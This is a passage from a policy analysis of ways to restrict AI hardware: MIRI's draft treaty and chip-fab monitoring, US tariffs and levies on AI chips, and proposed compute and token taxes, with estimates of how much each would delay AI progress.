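| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only at a declared and monitored site |
| Selling AI chips | Normally allowed between members, normally refused to anyone else |
| Selling equipment for making AI chips | Both council members must agree to sales between members; sales to anyone else normally refused |

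The training limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3 used about three times as much computation as the limit allows, and GPT-6 Astra used about 940 times as much. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can predict what a larger model will be able to do, and because algorithms would probably improve before the treaty took effect.

Each country would have 120 days to move its larger clusters to declared sites and register the type, number and location of the chips, with serial numbers where possible. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed.

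Monitoring would begin at the fabs, when a chip or its memory was made, and continue through packaging and assembly until the finished product reached a declared site. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the same limits and still requires fabs to be either monitored or closed.

The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, leaving enough to replace old ones and expand modestly for approved uses. If chips last five years, replacing a stock of 50 million H100 equivalents would take about 10 million a year on average, or roughly a third of what chipmakers are likely to sell in 2026. The treaty would also restrict research into better AI chips and manufacturing methods, so the replacements would not be much faster than the chips they replaced.

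Scher and colleagues considered an agreement that would dismantle the chip industry rather than supervise it. Without chips or fabs, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to build the hardware for superintelligence, which would give others time to intervene. They chose supervision because it would let people keep using existing AI systems and because they think inspectors could track the chips. If tracking failed, they would consider banning all new AI chips.

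### Checking the factories

Inspectors have monitored factories under international agreements before. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor the gates of certain former missile plants and weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to hold a missile. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras. Chips are harder to check than missiles because they are small and their appearance reveals little about what they can do, so inspectors would need to work inside the fab.

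Inspectors could count the wafers that enter production and the working chips that come out, but they would also need to know the yield, the share of dies that work. A wafer has room for about 65 large processor dies. If 80% of them worked and the fab reported only 70%, it could hide six or seven good dies per wafer. A line making 10,000 wafers a month could divert about 65,000 dies a month. To prevent this, inspectors would have to test the rejected dies or watch their destruction, much as the draft treaty requires for broken chips.

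Inspectors could compare the fab's figures with those of memory makers and packaging plants, because a diverted processor is of little use for AI without memory and packaging. Some of this accounting is already public. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a database that estimates how much of the world's advanced processor, memory and packaging supply goes to the leading AI chip designers. Such estimates are too rough to detect cheating, as shown by the wide range of estimates for the number of chips smuggled into China.

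Sales of new EUV machines would be easy to follow, but a secret fab could use older DUV machines, which SMIC uses. Inspectors would have to track new sales and also find machines that toolmakers sold years ago. The draft also covers other equipment, including tools for etching, testing and packaging.

A fab would still be hard to hide. Under the treaty, countries could look for one with satellites and other intelligence, protect whistleblowers and request inspections at short notice. Scher and colleagues judge that the supply chain would be "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate". They point out that most AI chips are made with versions of one TSMC process, probably at only two or three plants. They concede that China's own supply chain, which has grown since they wrote, is an exception.

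Their more detailed estimates concern chips that have already left the factory. They think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100 equivalents and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000 and think clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

By their figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the training limit, so a hidden cluster of 1,000 would take about 12 days. The same cluster would need about 30 years to match GPT-6 Astra's training run. Small secret projects could therefore break the rules without getting near the frontier if algorithms stopped improving. If they kept improving, inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters.

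These estimates come from supporters of the treaty, who say research on how to verify such agreements is still at an early stage. Monitoring devices built into the chips could make inspections easier, but versions that could withstand tampering by a government would take another two to five years to develop, according to an estimate the supporters cite. Until then, inspectors would have to stay at the data centres or make sure the chips were switched off.

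### Slower chips

A government could limit how powerful each chip is without limiting how many chips fabs make. Berglas proposed a version of this in 2008 to prevent dangerous AI. Burns (2024), in *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips*, supports a limit for different reasons. Packing more transistors into a chip concentrates heat, which requires elaborate cooling and encourages plans to rebuild the energy system around data centres. He thinks a limit would save energy, cut costs and let new companies into the market. He wants society to decide how much computing it needs, but doesn't propose a figure.

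Burns's explanation of past efficiency gains weakens the energy argument. He notes that the number of calculations a computer can do per unit of electricity doubled about every 1.6 years until 2009 and about every 2.3 years after that, and he attributes the improvement mainly to the packing of transistors that he wants to limit. Unless designers found other ways to save energy, a limit would make each calculation use more electricity than it otherwise would.

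Freezing chip power would also do little to slow AI, since developers could buy more chips. If chips normally double in power every two years, a two-year freeze would delay AI by about four months, assuming the number of chips sold grew as before. The delay would be shorter if companies bought extra chips to compensate.

Slowing the connections between chips might work better. Scher and colleagues point out that training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model. Chips with slow connections could therefore run models for users but not train large ones. The slowdown would have to be severe, because DeepSeek trained strong models on H800 chips despite their slower connections. Developers would also look for ways to train over slow connections, which is one reason the draft treaty restricts research into such methods.

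### Two American bills

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced two bills in 2026 that would affect AI hardware, but they focus on AI developers and data centres rather than fabs. On September 23, he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reported that some violations could lead to 20 years in prison, but thought the bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress.

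*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary from Sanders's Senate office, lists export controls among the ways to prevent other countries from building superintelligence, and includes no other hardware measure. The new department would also work with the State Department to seek international bans, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Such agreements could cover chip production, but the summary does not mention it.

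Sanders's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), could affect fabs more. It would stop construction of new data centres in the United States until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, it would also ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centres to countries without comparable safety, worker and environmental laws. If no other country had such laws, makers of AI chips under American control could sell only to existing American data centres, and the fabs would stay open but lose many of their orders.

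### Keeping phones, cars and hospitals supplied

Krueger argues that consumers would lose little besides AI if the world gave up a decade of progress in AI hardware, because phones and laptops haven't improved much lately. That may be true while people's current devices last, but people will eventually need new ones, and the same fabs make processors for phones and AI. Krueger wants smartphones and laptops to remain available but doesn't explain which fabs would stay open to make them, so nobody can estimate the plan's cost with any confidence.

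Scher and colleagues would keep the fabs running and separate the chips by type. They argue that AI accelerators are easy to recognise by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI. Phone processors could then leave the fab as usual, and so could chips for cars and medical equipment, many of which are made on older production lines. Hospitals could keep using existing AI systems, and companies could develop new ones for medical diagnosis.

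AI chips would become harder to distinguish from other chips once companies had a reason to blur the difference. Huawei already uses slower memory in many of its AI chips, and a rule based on HBM alone would encourage others to do the same. The draft acknowledges that there is no sharp line between AI chips and other chips, and relies instead on a cluster's total computing power. Inspectors can apply that test at a data centre but not at a factory, where they would need to keep updating a list of chip designs.

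### Paying the owners

Buying back the world's AI chips would be expensive but possible. The draft treaty prices 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 50 million H100 equivalents would cost about $1.6 trillion. The actual cost would probably be lower because newer chips cost less for the same computing power, although Krueger's mark-up would raise it. $1.6 trillion is little more than a quarter of what Bloomberg expects a year-long blockade of Taiwan to cost the world.

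Governments would also have to compensate the companies for lost future sales. TSMC brings in about $120 billion a year from high-performance computing, based on that segment's latest share of its revenue, and chip designers, memory makers and toolmakers would have claims too. Krueger doesn't estimate the total or say which governments would pay. Since Taiwan and the Netherlands would lose industries that matter far more to them than to larger countries, they would presumably want the United States and China to pay much of the compensation.

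The draft treaty would cost governments less because owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. Scher and colleagues note that if the United States had to take property, its constitution would allow this for public purposes with compensation. They accept that their plan would still hurt the industry and financial markets.

### Getting China, Taiwan and the United States to agree

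Neither the US nor the Chinese government currently wants such a treaty. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won the race to superintelligence would win outright, Roll Call reported. Chinese President Xi Jinping was visiting Washington that week, and Representative Ro Khanna urged the two presidents to agree on basic inspections and safety standards. Such an agreement would be far less than MIRI wants, but it resembles the early stages of the path MIRI suggests, which begins with joint declarations and shared information.

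China would gain a good deal from the treaty. American laboratories would have to stop training larger models, and Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead. But China would in effect be accepting the export controls it has spent years trying to escape. The United States could veto China's purchases of chipmaking equipment, and the limits on chip research would make it hard for China to catch up by itself.

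The United States also has far more AI computing power than China and could restart with that advantage if the treaty collapsed. China might therefore prefer Krueger's plan, which would remove most chips on both sides, while the United States would have more reason to prefer supervision.

Taiwan's position is harder still, because China claims the island and would hold a veto on the council. Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan's nuclear power arrangement as a precedent. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it follows its principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Taiwan can therefore accept inspections without joining a treaty. But the IAEA doesn't limit how much electricity Taiwan may produce, whereas the new council could cap the output of its most important industry. Taiwan would also give up some of the economic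 importance that gives other countries a reason to defend it.

MIRI argues that the agreement could work even if some countries did not join, as long as its members controlled advanced chips, fabs and access to cloud computing. That is plausible for countries with no chip industry, but the agreement would not work without China, which has its own fabs and trains models only months behind the American ones. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

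Supporters argue that the political will is lacking because leaders don't understand the danger, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them to agree. MIRI adds that policies often seem impossible until there is a crisis or a shift in public opinion. A crisis might well bring the two governments together, but it might also make each more afraid of falling behind.

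### How a halt would end

MIRI's draft treaty has no end date, and its drafters think the halt might last for decades. They suggest lifting it once researchers have a several-year record of solving AI safety problems and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong protection against misuse and an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. The draft sets no measurable test for these conditions. Major changes need the consent of both council members, so either country could keep the halt in place indefinitely.

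A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. For the United States that would include the fabs in Arizona, and for China it would include much of SMIC. A government determined to leave would probably refuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They suggest that the two countries could install switches to shut down each other's data centres, or make chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. The draft also permits military action as a last resort, which carries the dangers raised in the debate over striking data centres.

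Fabs kept open under a cap could increase production as soon as governments allowed it, and AI development could speed up again within months. Rebuilding dismantled fabs would take years, and probably longer than usual after a long halt, because the teams that knew how to run them would have broken up. Dismantling would therefore protect better against a hasty decision to restart, but it would be much harder to undo if AI turned out to be less dangerous than the plan's supporters feared.

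## United States tariffs and export levies on AI chips

Unlike a treaty, charges on chips don't require rival governments to agree, and the United States already imposes them. In 2025 it demanded a share of what Nvidia and AMD earn from selling AI chips to China, and since January 2026 it has had a 25% tariff on certain AI chips. The Trump administration wanted revenue, new factories at home and some control over what China gets, and it has repeatedly taken care not to slow AI.

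### A tariff that fits two chips

President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain chips on January 14, 2026, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026) defines the covered chips by their total processing performance and memory bandwidth. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. Memory bandwidth is how much data the chip can exchange with its memory each second. The tariff applies to a chip, or a computer containing it, only if both measures fall within one of two narrow bands.

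| Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

The White House named these two chips in its fact sheet, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*. The tariff does not cover the older H100, because its memory is too slow, or Nvidia's main Blackwell processors and Google's TPUv7, because they are too powerful, with scores well over 30,000.

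Even the covered chips pay nothing if the importer intends them for one of seven uses:

- data centres in the United States
- repairs and replacements
- research and development
- startups
- consumer products outside data centres, such as gaming computers and cars
- civilian industry outside data centres, such as factory robots
- the public sector

The commerce secretary can add more tariff exemptions. A facility counts as a data centre only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new electricity supply for AI, and smaller facilities must qualify under another exemption. The rule therefore favours the largest AI projects, which a government trying to slow AI would tax first.

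The United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 and collected the tariff on almost none of them, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). A 25% tariff on all of them would have raised about $36 billion. Hsiao attributes the difference to the data centre exemption, but many of those machines must have contained chips too new to fall within either of the bands the tariff covers. Ending the exemption would therefore change little unless the government also widened the bands.

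Data centres also face other tariffs, though computers make up most of their cost. CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* describes duties of 50% on steel, aluminium and many copper products, which are used in buildings, server racks, cooling and power equipment.

### A charge on sales to China

Because of its many exemptions, the January tariff falls mainly on chips that pass through the United States on their way elsewhere. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, by the law firm White & Case, describes it as a tariff on chips not intended for use in the country. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export goods, but the January proclamation forbids this.

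The charge falls mainly on chips bound for China, and it began as a private deal. In April 2025 the administration banned sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a weakened AI chip, and a comparable AMD chip. It reversed the ban in July but withheld the export licences. On August 6, Trump and Nvidia's chief executive agreed that the company would pay the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. Trump said he had asked for 20%. The Commerce Department issued the licences two days later, and AMD accepted the same terms. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, cites a Wall Street estimate that the deal would raise about $2 billion.

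The American constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The companies and the administration avoided the word "tax", and the payments were nominally voluntary, but the Tax Policy Center doubts that a payment is voluntary if a company cannot get a licence without it. The Supreme Court has read the ban strictly. In 1998 it struck down a harbour charge on exports because the amount depended on the value of the cargo instead of the services the ship used. A charge of 15% of revenue has the same defect because it also depends on the value of the goods, but the companies best placed to challenge it in court are the ones that want the licences.

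When Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 in December 2025, he raised the government's share to 25%. The January tariff covers the H200 at the same rate. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so the government can collect the money when they enter the United States for testing on their way to China. The charge is therefore an import duty in form, but a court might still ask why it applies only to chips that leave the country.

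The charge on exports has probably put more AI chips in China, because it came with permission to sell chips that the government had banned, though it may reduce sales a little compared with free trade. The Tax Policy Center expects it to encourage smuggling, sales through middlemen and Chinese production.

### Wider tariffs and more exemptions

The January proclamation also set out a second phase, with "significant" tariffs on chips, chipmaking equipment and products that contain chips, to follow once trade talks had finished. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had to report to Trump by July 1 on the market for data centre chips, so that Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. The government had not published that report by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*).

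Politico then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the second phase might cover laptops, game consoles and data centre servers. Officials had said privately that the January exemptions might not continue, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of the story. The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that on September 2 Lutnick promised a "targeted" and "thoughtful" policy. Companies that produce in the United States would pay nothing, and others should expect tariffs. The data centre exemption was still under review in late October, and no second phase had taken effect by early December.

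The administration was also preparing tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows them in response to unfair foreign practices. On November 25 the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) found that 14 economies had built more factories than their markets justified and that this harmed American business. It proposed tariffs of up to 15% on goods from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the European Union, and 20% on most Chinese goods. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) reports that comments close on January 5, 2027 and hearings begin on January 25.

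The proposed Section 301 tariffs leave out semiconductors, according to *美301新關稅點名台灣 稅率上限15%* (陳, 2026). 三立新聞網's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記* reports that they would also exempt computers and servers from Taiwan, although USTR has kept an alternative plan with rates of up to 25%. The exemption is odd because USTR's complaint against Taiwan is largely about state support for high-tech manufacturing, as 張 (2026) explains in *美301調查出爐！對台稅率最高15% 貿易代表署列台灣｢不合理行為及政策｣*.

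A separate Section 301 case covers only Chinese chips. They already face a 50% tariff, and a second tariff, set at zero for now, will increase on June 23, 2027, to a rate the government has not yet announced, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Issues Affirmative Determination in China Semiconductor Section 301 Investigation* (2026). This would barely affect American AI developers, because they do not depend on Chinese AI chips.

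The administration has now protected AI hardware from its own tariffs three times. It exempted semiconductors and chipmaking equipment from the worldwide tariffs of April 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *The Impact of US Tariffs and Trade Policy on Data Centers* (2025). It exempted American data centres in January 2026, and chips again in the November proposal. The economic reason is the scale of AI capital spending, which came to about 1.2% of American GDP in 2025, according to *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes the tariffs.

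One administration that wants AI to grow quickly made all these decisions, so they are limited evidence of what another administration would do. A president who wanted to slow AI could use Section 232 to tax data centre chips without a new law, provided the commerce secretary found that the imports threatened national security. But the same companies would object, and the threat to economic growth would be just as large.

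### The trade group's estimate

The most detailed estimate of a wider tariff's effects comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members would have to pay it. CCIA's October paper, *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), estimates that such a tariff would put about $900 billion of American data centre investment at risk between 2027 and 2031, along with 474,000 jobs. The June version, *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), describes the method.

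CCIA first converts the tariff into a tax on building data centres. Computing equipment makes up 78% of the cost, the United States imports about 80% of that equipment, and the tariff is 25%:

78% × 80% × 25% = 15.6%

This assumes that buyers pay the whole tariff. CCIA then assumes how much planned investment each kind of builder would cancel, move abroad or delay beyond the period. The largest cloud companies account for 60% of investment and would lose 10% of theirs. Developers that build data centres with borrowed money account for 30% and would lose 40%. Everyone else would lose 20%:

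(60% × 10%) + (30% × 40%) + (10% × 20%) = 20%

In June, CCIA applied a 20% loss to $2.25 trillion of investment and got $450 billion. The October estimate uses the same model with a larger investment base. If the loss is still 20%, the base must be $4.5 trillion, or $900 billion a year for five years. That is believable, since world spending on AI chips and data centres is nearing $1 trillion a year and about 72% of new computing power goes to the United States.

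The estimated response to price is harder to believe. If a 15.6% rise in cost reduces investment by 20%, each 1% of extra cost reduces it by about 1.3%. This ratio follows from the loss rates that CCIA assumed for the three groups, not from an estimate based on past behaviour. The June version also gives results for milder tariffs, which readers can use to calculate the same ratio.

| Tariff | Tax on construction | Investment lost | Loss for each 1% of extra cost |
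|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, including servers | 15.6% | 20% | 1.3% |
| 10%, including servers | 6.2% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 25%, servers exempt | 4.7% | 8% | 1.7% |
| 10%, servers exempt | 1.9% | 3.6% | 1.9% |

Each percentage point of tax does more damage when the tax is small. This is odd, because CCIA argues that a large tax makes many projects fail outright, while a small one should mostly reduce profits.

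CCIA bases the 40% loss among developers on the argument that they expect to earn 11% to 19% a year on their own money, and a 15.6% rise in costs would use up roughly all of that. This compares a one-time cost with a yearly return, but the conclusion can still be right. Suppose a developer borrows 70% of the cost at 8% interest, buys equipment that lasts five years, and expects to earn 15% a year on the 30% it puts in itself. If costs rise by 15.6% and income stays the same, the developer loses money. If it can charge customers 15.6% more, its return is 15% again.

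Many developers could probably charge more, at least while computing power is scarce, because their American competitors would face the same tariff. AI companies kept buying memory in 2026 even as prices rose steeply. CCIA itself says that chips and servers are in short supply, which suggests buyers would accept a higher price. So a 20% loss is nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle, though it could be about right if the AI boom faded and customers became harder to find.

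ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* similarly estimates that a 25% chip tariff would cut American purchases of information and communications technology by 26%, or $12.5 billion. Those figures imply a market of only $48 billion, about a third of the value of the processing units the country imported in six months, so they are a poor guide to AI spending.

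CCIA's $900 billion figure would also overstate the effect on AI worldwide. It includes data centres that companies would build in Canada, Ireland, the Nordic countries or the Gulf instead, which would still train and run AI models. In November, Trump announced a plan to tax American companies that build data centres abroad, which could discourage this (Deutscher, 2026, *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*). Even with such a tax, foreign companies could buy many of the chips that American ones gave up.

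If none of this happened, and the United States bought 20% fewer AI chips without other countries buying them instead, the world would install about 14% fewer new chips. At the growth rates used earlier, after two years AI would be a little over three weeks behind where it would have been without the tariff. The delay would never exceed about four weeks, however long the tariff lasted. The government would collect about $110 billion a year from the remaining investment, and CCIA leaves this revenue out when it counts the cost to the economy.

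An actual second phase would probably be milder because of promises the United States has already made in trade deals. American Action Forum's *A Semi Semiconductor Tariff* estimates that these deals would reduce the cost of a chip tariff from $31 billion to $10 billion. It assumes that half of Taiwan's chips would enter free and the rest would pay 10%, and that most goods from Mexico, where companies assemble many AI servers, would pay nothing.

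### Tariffs that help pay for new fabs

The second phase might eventually increase the supply of AI chips. Lutnick favours letting each company import chips duty-free up to a limit based on how much it has committed to produce in the United States. If the limit matched the commitment exactly, a company that promised to make $1 billion of chips could import another $1 billion and save $250 million in duty. The saving would subsidise new fabs, which need help because TSMC's production costs are 50% higher in Arizona than in Taiwan, according to CCIA.

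A company could also import duty-free for years while it built its fab, long before the fab produced any chips. ITIF wants companies that invest in data centres to qualify as well, which would restore much of the present exemption.

Some American fabs would replace plants that TSMC would otherwise have built in Taiwan, adding nothing to world supply. But a subsidy would also make additional plants more attractive to build. Tariffs on chipmaking equipment, which the January proclamation also allows, would weaken that incentive by raising the cost of every machine an American fab imports. If the subsidy exceeded that extra cost, the chip tariff would make AI chips more expensive in the late 2020s but more plentiful in the 2030s.

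## Proposals to tax chips and computing to slow AI

The Trump administration exempted most AI chips from its tariffs because it wanted AI to grow quickly. Others want to make AI computing more expensive. They usually call this a compute tax, though it could fall on chips, computing time or tokens (the pieces of text that models process).

### The debate in 2026

Interest grew quickly in the first half of the year. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the Wall Street Journal in May that the idea had come up "only in very select circles" six months earlier, according to PYMNTS. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, called the tax "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation", a remark the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) quotes to criticize. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, wants the United States to tax AI instead of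 labour. This would be a major change, because individual income taxes raised $2.6 trillion in 2025, more than half of federal revenue, as Angelo (2026) reports in *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it's time to 'stop taxing labor'*.

Korinek himself opposes the tax. He and Lee Lockwood compare it to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution" in *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). They would rather tax what people consume, including AI services. They would consider taxing AI systems directly only if those systems began running companies and reinvesting the profits on their own.

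Other proponents want to slow AI because they fear what more capable systems might do. *Data Taxation*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, would tax the data that developers use for training. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz prefers a tax on training runs that rises more than proportionally with their size, and suggests taxing AI hardware as another option. He argues against taxing each use of a model, because developers would respond by training the most powerful model they could to make each use worth the tax.

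The bills in Congress mostly aim to help workers and communities. Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would charge AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever raised more. The rates would rise with unemployment, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a tax on the receipts of data centre operators. Representative Andrea Salinas would charge large data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy). Wyden announced further plans in October in *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (Senate Finance Committee, 2026).

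Casar has said that an AI tax should also slow job losses, but these rates are too low to slow AI much. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so Salinas's tax would cost the chip's owner about $120 a year. Over five years, that is about 2% of the chip's price.

### Where the tax could fall

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists only two taxes on chips: one on the computer equipment in data centres and one on imports or exports of AI chips. A government could also tax chips as they leave the factory. The table compares the main tax options for slowing AI.

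| What the tax falls on | Who pays the government | Ease of collection | Separates AI from other computing | Covers training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab output | A few chipmakers | Easiest | Poorly, unless the rate depends on the chip's design | Yes |
| Chip sales | Chip designers | Easy, except for chips that designers keep | Well | Yes |
| Computing time | Data centre operators | Hard inside companies that own their data centres | Poorly | Yes, if it covers companies' own use |
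| Electricity | Data centre operators | Easy, because meters exist | Poorly | Yes |
| Tokens | AI companies | Hard | Very well | No |

A tax at the factory would be easy to collect for the same reasons that AI hardware is easy to regulate. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) write that the hardware can be detected and quantified, people can be denied access to it, and its supply chain is concentrated. But a factory tax could also fall on phone processors, which the same factories make. According to *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), measures further up the supply chain are generally blunter. A foundry knows which design it is printing, though, so a government could tax only designs above a set performance level, as the American tariff does.

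A percentage tax at the factory would have to be very high to have much effect. TSMC earns about $120 billion a year from high-performance computing, while the world spends nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres. A 100% tax on those sales would add only about 12% to the total. A fixed charge for each unit of computing power avoids this problem, because it comes to the same amount wherever the government collects it. It would also cover processors that have no sale price to tax because Google designs them and keeps them for its own data centres.

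Computing time is harder to define. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) asks whether the tax would cover a graphics chip drawing a video game or a phone correcting its owner's spelling. He expects any definition to be either so narrow that companies avoid the tax by relabelling their work, or so broad that it covers everything with a processor. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act puts a price on computational processing but measures it in units of 10 kilobytes of data, as the tax columnist Andrew Leahey (2026) points out. Data volume is a poor measure of computation, because streaming a film moves far more data than asking a large model a hard question, though the question may take far more calculation.

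*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) finds a gap in most of these designs. A tax on rented computing encourages large companies to build their own data centres. Taxing the companies' own use as well would close the gap, but the government would have to charge by the unit because there would be no rental price to take a percentage of. A tax on electricity covers every kind of AI work but also falls on ordinary cloud computing. A token tax applies only to AI but misses the training that produces new models.

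In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make the most detailed case for token taxes. They propose that cloud companies check how many tokens each AI company processed. If that failed, tax officials would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. Only the inspections would work today, because the other two steps have unsolved technical problems. Companies can also divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, use hidden tokens while a model reasons, or run a freely available model on their own machines.

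Token taxes are well suited to their purpose of replacing lost revenue from wages, but poorly suited to slowing AI. Irwin and colleagues, like Korinek and Lockwood, would exempt businesses that use AI to make something else. In an example from a New York Times survey, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, someone who asks ChatGPT for a love letter would pay the tax, but someone using it to build an advertising campaign would not. AI research would also be exempt. If the tax reduced consumer use, laboratories might move the spare chips to research.

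### Who bears the tax

The company that pays the tax may not be the one that bears its cost. Faivre and Cen explain that this depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. AI chips are currently scarce, and chipmakers cannot quickly make more.

Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make, fabs can make a million a year, and buyers will take them all at $40,000 each. A government then adds a 100% tax. If the seller kept its price at $40,000, buyers would have to pay $80,000 and many chips would go unsold. The seller would do better to cut its price to $20,000. Buyers would then still pay $40,000 and take the same million chips. The government would collect $20 billion a year, all of it out of the seller's profit, and AI development would not slow.

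In this example, the seller could cover its production costs until the tax reached 300%. A seller with no close rival might cut output at a lower tax rate to keep its price up, and a foundry might switch some lines to phone processors if those became more profitable. Sellers in the real market could probably still absorb a substantial tax, since TSMC's gross margin is about 66% and chip designers add their own margin.

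The tax would reduce the number of chips over several years, because lower profits would discourage companies from building new fabs. New fabs take three to five years to reach full output, so a tax that began in 2027 would have much of its effect after 2030. This delay is a serious weakness for anyone who expects dangerous AI within two or three years. It also means the tax would at first weaken the companies that pay for new fabs while having little effect on AI developers.

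### What a 100% tax would do

Now suppose that chipmakers can adjust their output and pass on the whole tax. A 100% tax on AI computing doubles its price. If computing gets 30% cheaper each year, the price returns to its old level when

2 × 0.7^t = 1, so t = ln 2 / ln(1/0.7) ≈ 1.9 years

After 1.9 years, the tax would still have an effect, because computing would cost half as much without it. But buyers would be paying the same prices as today, and AI developers are managing to expand at those prices.

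The effect on the number of chips depends on how buyers respond. If the tax doubles the price and buyers spend the same total, including the tax, they buy half as many chips. The stock of AI chips then gradually approaches half the size it would otherwise have reached. If the stock had been doubling every 10 months, slightly slower than its recent pace, it would be about five months behind after one year and seven or eight after two. The delay would level off at about 10 months, however long the tax lasted.

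If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a stock of chips 10 months behind schedule delays AI by only about four months. The table gives results for other rates, assuming a worldwide tax.

| Tax rate | Fall in chip purchases | Eventual delay in the stock of chips | Eventual delay in AI | Tax raised from each $100 that buyers spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 9 days | 4 days | $2 |
| 25% | 20% | 3 months | 6 weeks | $20 |
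| 100% | 50% | 10 months | 4 months | $50 |
| 300% | 75% | 20 months | 9 months | $75 |

A constant percentage tax therefore delays the growth of AI computing but doesn't slow it in the long run. To slow the growth, the rate would have to keep rising. Keeping the price of chips at twice today's level would take a tax of 186% after one year and 308% after two. Holding yearly purchases at today's number would eventually take a much higher tax, because buyers' budgets are growing while chips get cheaper. If those budgets kept growing at their old pace, the rate would have to reach 130% after one year, about 430% after two and nearly 2,700% after four. AI would then be about four months further behind after two years than without the tax, and about a year behind after four.

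A fixed charge per unit of computing power would rise as a percentage of the chip price as chips got cheaper. If it started out equal to the price, it would be 143% of the price a year later and 204% after two years. A unit of computing power could never cost less than it does today, so purchases would eventually grow only as fast as budgets. The stock of chips would then grow about 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, AI would advance at about four-fifths of its former pace.

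Better algorithms would weaken even a tax on calculations. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a developer that halves the calculations a model needs to write the code for a website, which also halves the tax. They object that the code would still replace as much human work as before. The tax would also do less to slow AI over time. With efficiency tripling each year, the tax on a given task would fall by two-thirds a year unless the government raised the rate.

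### Raising money or slowing AI

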